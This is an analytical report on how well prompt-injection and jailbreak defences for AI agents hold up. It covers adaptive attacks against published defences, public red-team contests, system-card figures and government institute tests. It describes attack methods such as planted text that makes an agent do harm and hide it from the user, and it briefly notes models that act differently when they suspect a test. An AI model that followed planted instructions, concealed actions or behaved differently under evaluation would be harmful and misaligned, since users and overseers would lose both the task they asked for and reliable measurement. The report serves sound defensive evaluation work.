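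- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times.

Nasr and colleagues used four methods of attack. The first, which they applied only to RPO, used the model's internal calculations to choose better wording. The second was reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model made five attempts per session, received a score after each, and was trained to repeat what worked. The third was an automated search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising attempts and a second model scored the results, for up to 800 queries. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They chose the methods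 they expected to work best against each defence, so no defence faced all four.

Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and they beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, they redirected the model to the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

For the other eight, Nasr and colleagues ran the automated search on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools. They say most of the twelve defences originally had attack success rates near zero, but they give the developers' exact figure for only one of these eight, MetaSecAlign. They measured the other static rates below themselves, using one standard attack template. MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The figures for the other defences are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the heading names GPT-5 Mini.

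| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive, on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
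| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% | – | 73% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, cutting the attacker's success rate by less than a third, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Protect AI's detector reduced the number of completed tasks by as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

Some defences lowered the attack success rate more on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini. Spotlighting reduced it from 75% to 47%, a large drop even for a test with only 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust, which fits their Gemini results better than their GPT-5 Mini ones. They expect that a bigger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied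 a lot between runs.

In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search also needed few queries, with a median of 13 against Gemini with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard more than tripled the number, but a program that can run unattended can easily make 46 queries.

Attackers did better when they knew how a defence worked, but they often succeeded without knowing. The MELON paper's title calls it a "provable defense", but on the Llama 3.3 model the search succeeded against it in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, and in 95% when the attacker had a full description. With the description, the attacker found text that triggered the harmful action in the real run but not in MELON's second run.

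### What the human attackers achieved

Contestants beat every challenge, even though the organisers didn't tell them which models or defences they were attacking. In the 29 scenarios where Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours people because hundreds of contestants count as one attacker, while the search gets only one run. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. In late 2025, a skilled person and a good program were therefore about equally successful, and the crowd did better largely because it was large and varied. A widely used product also faces many attackers, so the contestants' collective figure is still the better guide for such a product.

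The share of individual submissions that succeeded was far lower than 100%. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.8% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.0%, after rounding, with it. MELON made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but at least one still did. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% without the defence to 43.7% with it. Neither comparison is precise, since contestants ranged from experts to beginners and could put as much effort as they liked into each challenge. But they show that the same contest can yield a success rate of 100% or close to zero, depending on whether the rate is calculated per scenario or per attempt.

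### Why a static test misleads

Before publishing a static result, a developer can adjust the defence to the list of attacks and rerun the test until few get through. Many developers also train their defences on similar attacks. A low attack success rate then mostly measures how well the defence fits the list.

Suppose that 90 of 100 known attacks pose as urgent orders from an administrator. A filter that learns to recognise urgent orders blocks all 90, and the developer can report a 10% attack success rate. An attacker who rewrites the same request as a routine note about office procedure will probably get past the filter. The reported rate is correct for the known attacks but is almost useless for predicting how the filter will perform against this attacker. Nasr and colleagues found much the same with real filters, where many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful.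 A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many innocent messages.

In ordinary machine learning, a system that has learned its test examples too closely may still do fairly well, because most new cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker looks for cases that differ from them.

Listed attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, points out that people usually wrote them to beat other models. The standard template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the seven add-on defences or with none. A vendor could therefore have truthfully claimed 0% attack success on GPT-5 Mini for any of the seven, or for a product that did nothing. The adaptive search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

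Part of the gap between static and adaptive results comes from the number of attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li held 21 scenarios fixed and found success rates of 0% to 1% on the attacker's first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% over fifteen adaptive rounds. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 14% of the time even if the attacker learned nothing. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of two sorts of optimised string is better evidence that adaptation itself helps.

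The gap between static and adaptive success rates also varies between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. A buyer therefore can't correct a static score by adding a standard amount. Static tests are still useful for rejecting a defence, because one that fails against static attacks will fail against adaptive ones too.

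### How far the re-tests can be trusted

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, not at random, so the failure of all twelve doesn't establish the failure rate for defences in general. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, in which the agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, because their attack could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Athalye and colleagues had likewise set aside two defences with proofs. The recorded failures therefore concern defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack.

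The researchers also gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. This is a weak objection to the search results, since the search usually needed fewer than a hundred queries. It is a stronger objection to the reinforcement learning results, where they ran 32 sessions per test case and retrained the attacking model as they went.

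The scores also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed the tests that each defence's developers had used. The 98% for RPO measures harmful answers, while the 96% for MetaSecAlign measures unwanted actions by an agent. Even defences tested on AgentDojo can only be compared fairly if they were run on the same underlying model.

A more practical objection is that researchers mostly attacked one defence at a time, while companies use several. *The Attacker Moves Second* partly answers this. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3, so its results with a filter can be compared with those of ordinary Llama with the same filter. With PIGuard, the search succeeded in 64% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign and 61% against ordinary Llama, so the retraining added no protection. With MELON, the retraining lowered the rate from 95% to 84%. *Adversarial Example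 Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combining weak defences for image classifiers gave little more protection than the individual defences did. These results don't cover a company that also monitors accounts, bans abusers and repairs its filters each week.

Most of these results narrow the developers' claims rather than refute them. MetaSecAlign's 2% may be accurate for the static attacks its developers used, but the 96% shows that it is a poor guide to other attacks. Data Sentinel's developers made a broader claim, reporting that it missed almost no attacks, even adaptive ones. A stronger adaptive attack contradicts the natural reading of that claim.

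Few outsiders can repeat the strongest attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The team could reproduce only one openly available adaptive attacker, which they say rarely succeeds even against older models. The researchers' caution is reasonable, but it leaves developers of new defences without the attacks they most need to test against.

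### Replies from the defences' developers

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen image defences before publishing. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't respond. Disputes in such cases were short because anyone could run the released code and check.

Other developers respond by repairing the defence. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) described an image defence accepted at a leading security conference whose test code contained a bug. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. The developers added a component, which Carlini broke with another one-line change, and then began work on a further fix. The published paper still describes the original version of the defence.

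Nasr and colleagues include no replies from the developers of the twelve defences they tested, so their paper doesn't show whether those developers accept the results or have since made changes. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), two other groups also broke StruQ, one of the twelve, with adaptive attacks, and one of these groups succeeded nearly every time on one benchmark.

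Schulhoff, who helped run the human contest, concludes from the same experiments that "AI Guardrails don't work". The paper he co-wrote is more measured and describes filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks. Schulhoff also says that guardrails didn't discourage contestants, even when they took longer to beat. But the contestants were competing for prizes and risked nothing by failing, so their persistence is weak evidence of how a thief who risks losing an account would behave.

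### Defences that have held so far

Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe ran one of the few independent adaptive tests that a defence has passed. They tested Progent, which uses ordinary software to check each of an agent's tool calls against rules about what the agent may do. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handmade attack designed against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

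The 2.6% figure for the adaptive attack is less reassuring than it looks, because it suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the old attacks, so a strong adaptive attack should do at least as well as the static one, which reached 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues used a single template for the adaptive attack and describe their result as one small data point.

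They also point out that nobody has yet tested CaMeL and similar defences with the kind of independent, varied attacks that broke the twelve. CaMeL's developers report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within its threat model. Schulhoff had argued that CaMeL fails when a task requires both reading and sending email, but in February 2026 he added a correction saying that the attack he described doesn't work against it.

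A much simpler protection also did well in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract planted secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting known secrets, such as passwords, but such a check can't tell whether an agent should pay an invoice. As Glukhov and colleagues argued, a model might also disguise a secret, so the result of zero leaks depends on whether the testers could recognise a disguised one.

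Other recent successes come from tests by the defences' own developers. *MINE* (2026) reports good results against an attacker with full knowledge of its filter, and *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that no adaptive attack could authorise a forbidden action. Both tests are more demanding than a fixed list of attacks. However, most of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their developers' adaptive tests.

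Models themselves have also become harder to fool, though a good result can go out of date when attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that by autumn 2026 attacks from a large human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. It got the models they tested, including four versions of Gemini, to take actions the user hadn't requested. The actions were harmless by design, and the tests ran without Google's additional protections outside the model. But when they made the attacker more capable and left the targets unchanged, every target's resistance fell substantially.

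## Tests of released models by developers, government institutes and public contests

Commercial models usually combine several defences. Developers, government institutes and the organisers of public contests attack these models and publish some of the results. Their figures show large improvements in the best-defended models since 2024 and little or no improvement in some others.

One company, Gray Swan, contributed to most of the published figures on agents. It ran two large public contests, helped build the benchmark that Anthropic now uses to compare models, and makes Shade, an automated attacker that developers use in their own tests.

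### How repeated attempts change a success rate

Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a chance p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Attackers can often make many attempts with little effort. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that one instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so every visit by an agent is another attempt.

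Success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a Gray Swan benchmark that used "very strong" injections. The table also includes figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which come from a different benchmark.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
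|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate over many attempts because it treats every scenario as equally hard. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker will have succeeded in only about 10% of them, while the formula predicts 63%. The formula can also underestimate the rate because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Nobody can reliably work out a many-attempt rate from a one-attempt rate, so developers need to publish both.

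### What developers publish about their own models

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares models from several developers on 1,130 attacks. People wrote the attacks during a Gray Swan contest with 28 scenarios, and the benchmark includes only those that worked well across different models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but used other developers' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards active.

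| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The table leaves out Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because the attacks come from a contest whose entrants targeted that model, so its result isn't directly comparable. The test is static for the other models because nobody adapted the attacks to each one.

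Anthropic's coding test comes closer to an adaptive attack. Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human input, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. It also ran the test with and without "thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

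| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

About one attempt in 180 worked against Opus 5 with thinking on, but Shade broke 13 scenarios, a third of the total. If the successes had been spread evenly across scenarios, the same rate would have broken about 27. The share of attempts is an adequate measure for a company that expects an occasional careless attack, but the share of scenarios is more relevant for one that faces determined attackers.

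The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but some of it may be because the attacker, Shade, had trained against earlier models and learned their weaknesses before Anthropic tested the latest ones. However, Shade also had an advantage, because Anthropic let it train on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The card doesn't show which effect was larger. Anthropic's earlier cards included a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the company was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

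An agent's resistance to attack also depends on where it works. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 varied about tenfold across the four settings tested, and that the model did much worse in a browser than in coding. For the browser test, professional red-teamers attacked the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The testers chose those scenarios, so real attackers may find weaknesses that the scenarios don't cover. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

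Anthropic's newer system cards report good results on prompt injection and more mixed results on harmful requests from users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. It set the cyber safeguards to allow a wider margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms, so some users will have harmless requests refused.

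Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat easier to persuade than Mythos 5 when a harmful request was framed as legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Mythos 5.1 also sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

The same card shows that a product's standing instructions, or system prompt, can greatly affect how a model responds. In simulated conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time on Anthropic's website, which has one. These weren't jailbreak tests, but they show that a company building its own product on a model can't assume the model will behave as well there as it does in the developer's product.

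Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic called the safeguards equally robust. If so, most of the removed blocks were probably false alarms, and users gained a lot without losing security. Checking this would require comparing attack success rates for both versions against the same adaptive attacker, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

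Other developers also use Shade. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded tasks from coding agents and personal assistants, inserting Shade's text at a point an outsider could reach. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report cautions against comparing models on this test because Shade had trained against Claude models. An attacker that has learned Claude's weaknesses may miss those of another model and make it look more secure than it is.

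Developers also choose which tests to publish and when to drop them. Anthropic retired a benchmark based on Gray Swan's 2025 contest because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. This was sensible, since the benchmark no longer distinguished one Claude model from the next, but readers lost a series they could have followed over time. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the Opus 5 card that results for older models vary between cards as it updates its tests, so comparisons between models are more reliable within one card than across cards.

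### What government institutes found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body established in 2023, works with leading AI companies to stress-test guardrails. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards would have.

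Some systems took much longer to jailbreak than earlier ones. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an existing public jailbreak to the first model. For the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute's claim of a 40-fold increase is based on these times.

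The time increased because the second model resisted known jailbreaks and a new one was slow to develop. If someone published the new jailbreak, other attackers might again need only minutes to get past the safeguards, until the developer fixed the flaw. How long an attack continues to take seven hours in practice therefore depends on how well attackers keep new jailbreaks secret and how quickly the developer discovers them. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such an attack. It also argues that imperfect guardrails can delay misuse of a dangerous capability while governments and others prepare for it.

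Two models are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, and UK AISI doesn't claim one. It found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even on a well-defended model, jailbreaks for other harmful requests were often much easier to find than those for biological misuse. Protection could also vary within one category of misuse, with some harmful requests needing no jailbreak. Models whose parameters anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because a user can remove the refusal training cheaply and switch off any separate classifier.

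Readers can't match the 40-fold figure to a developer's claim because UK AISI doesn't name the two models. The institute says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Sharing results privately helps developers fix flaws before attackers learn of them, and companies might be less willing to cooperate if the institute published every failure. But the public gets the trend without the evidence to check any particular product.

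*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

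CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best attack succeeded in 81% of tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly where the agent was working. Researchers found the same gap between static and adaptive attacks in published defences, but this was a commercial model that had just improved on its predecessor.

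CAISI also broke down its results by the harm involved. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. Some tasks still failed after repeated attempts. If all had been equally easy, 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Attacks that downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, often succeeded. Attacks that stole large amounts of data succeeded less often but could do enormous harm. The average is a poor measure of risk because it counts these attacks the same as sending a harmless email.

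CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. In the centre's tests, attackers more easily tricked DeepSeek agents into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over login details. A US government body has an obvious interest in such a comparison, so results from a contest in which participants couldn't see the models' names are a useful check.

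### Public contests

In spring 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long contest to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on agents using 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports nearly 2,000 participants and more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of attempts. Successful attacks got agents to reveal private data, make illegal financial transactions and break other rules, and every model failed at least once.

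A second contest focused on indirect prompt injection, or attacks through planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, did coding tasks in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both do the harm and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to check further.

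The contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate in the 2025 contest was similar, at 3.4%. But the second contest used different models and tasks, and it was harder because the agent had to hide the attack, so the similar rates don't show that models had failed to improve.

The success rate here also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues use a lower success rate that also counts the attempts participants abandoned as obvious failures.

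Attackers had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and the highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 (the final results left out four scenarios from an opening round). They also broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, which supports CAISI's concern about DeepSeek. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, is American, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security.

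After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to test how well they transferred. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the most resistant model can therefore reuse the attack on weaker ones, but practising on a weak model helps much less with a strong one.

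One family of almost identical attacks, which presented the planted text as controls for a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think that such attacks exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions, and they recommend designs that limit what an agent can do. The result weakens the case for using two different models as a safeguard, because one attack may work on both.

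Successful attacks continued at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest. If contestants had been using up a small number of flaws, the rate should have fallen. But the contest lasted only three weeks, and developers weren't fixing the models as attacks came in.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. Contestants did know more than most real attackers would, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the rates average over everyone who chose to take part, including beginners, and a skilled attacker could do much better, so they aren't an upper bound for skilled attackers. Four of the five families of widely transferable attacks each came from a single contestant. An attack over several turns might also succeed where these failed.

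Outsiders can't fully check the results because the organisers released their testing software but only 95 of the attacks. All 95 had worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and UK AISI and CAISI received the full data. Publishing the rest would have helped real attackers, but without them, a company choosing an agent has to ask Gray Swan to rerun the most informative attacks.

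### Whether newer models are harder to break

According to Anthropic's figures, its models have become harder to attack through planted text, including when outsiders wrote the attacks. The chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The improvement is much larger in the coding test, but that result is harder to interpret because Shade had trained on earlier models.

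On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5, while the other two versions of GPT-5.6 scored worse than GPT-5.5. Contestants in 2026 likewise found Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 easier to break than Opus 4.5. A company that chooses a smaller version of a new model to save money may therefore get weaker protection than it had before.

Gemini 3 Pro resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the contest organisers reran their collection of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because the collection included attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the organisers took at most nine such attacks from each of 41 scenarios, or at most 369 in total. Even if all of those had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, they would account for less than half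 of the 29-point difference.

More capable models aren't reliably more secure. Using data from the 2025 contest, UK AISI found that scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. In the 2026 contest, the relationship was weak and could easily have been due to chance. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. UK AISI attributes most of the differences in safeguards to how much effort developers put into them, which also explains why a new release can improve in one area and not in another.

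### Whether developers' figures agree with outsiders'

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 have at least three published success rates per attempt: 0.5% in the 2026 contest, 2.5% when the organisers reran successful attacks, and 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. The rates are consistent because they cover different sets of attacks. The contest figure includes poor attempts by beginners, while the rerun used only attacks that had already beaten at least one model.

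The ranking of models is more consistent than the rates. Claude models were the most resistant in the 2026 contest and again in Anthropic's comparison a few months later. The contest's organisers hid the models' names from participants, so it is unlikely that contestants went easier on one company.

However, the two results aren't fully independent. Gray Swan supplied the attacks for both, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the contest paper. Developers were also given the attacks on their own models to use in improving them. Anthropic could have trained later Claude models on attacks resembling those in its new benchmark. That would make the models more secure against such attacks, but a good score would then be weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones.

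Outsiders sometimes run tests that a developer's published results leave out. VentureBeat reported that jailbreak attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time when the attacks continued over several turns. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures, so the test doesn't contradict a published number. The results suggest that a low success rate for single messages is a poor guide to the rate when a user persists.

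Guardrails can make a model difficult for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts and sent others to the less capable Opus 4.8. In a security test of the whole product, these responses show the guardrail working as intended. But outsiders need special access, which only Anthropic can grant, to test how the model would behave if an attacker got past the guardrail.

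Realistic tests may also become harder to build. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model resists planted text more often when it recognises a test, artificial scenarios will produce attack success rates that are too low, whoever runs the tests.

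## Model launches whose safeguards were attacked in public

Once a model launches, anyone can attack it, and the developer often has to respond publicly within a day or two. The disputes over two Anthropic launches are unusually well documented. In February 2025, the company invited the public to attack its new classifiers and agreed that some of the attacks had worked. In June 2026, it disputed one attack on Claude Fable 5 and called another minor, but still withdrew the model for nearly three weeks because of a US government order.

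### Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025

The prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of invited attacks. The public demonstration used a later version that used less compute and refused fewer harmless questions, and participants broke it within a week.

Many jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request as an innocent one, so a classifier that blocks many innocent chemistry questions will also block many of these jailbreaks. Anthropic probably lost some of this protection when it reduced false alarms, and the hours spent testing the prototype couldn't measure how much.

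Later in 2025, Anthropic listed classifiers as one of six parts of its safeguards plan, alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. It also reported human red teaming of earlier classifiers separately from its tests of the versions it was about to release, so readers could tell which system each result described.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude Fable 5

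Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In April, it had given the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had said it would release such capabilities widely once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. At the June launch, Anthropic called its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It also gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

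The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The launch post made several claims about attacks:

- An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours.
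- Outside red teams had found none on long tasks for agents.
- An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques.
- The classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, in a test where nobody tried to evade them.

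Anthropic also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing. The company said that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before attackers could use them widely. News reports simplified parts of Anthropic's account. CyberScoop, for example, attributed the 1,000 hours to internal and external red teams together, while Anthropic had attributed them to the external bounty alone.

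Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that one restriction, hidden from users, made the model give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic apologised within a day and said it would make the restriction visible. Hidden restrictions are a problem for outside testers as well as customers, because testers can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a restriction or from a lack of ability.

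### Pliny's claimed bypass

The first public challenge came in launch week from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models. Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts, and to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt.

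Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. According to the company, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers working. The company also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

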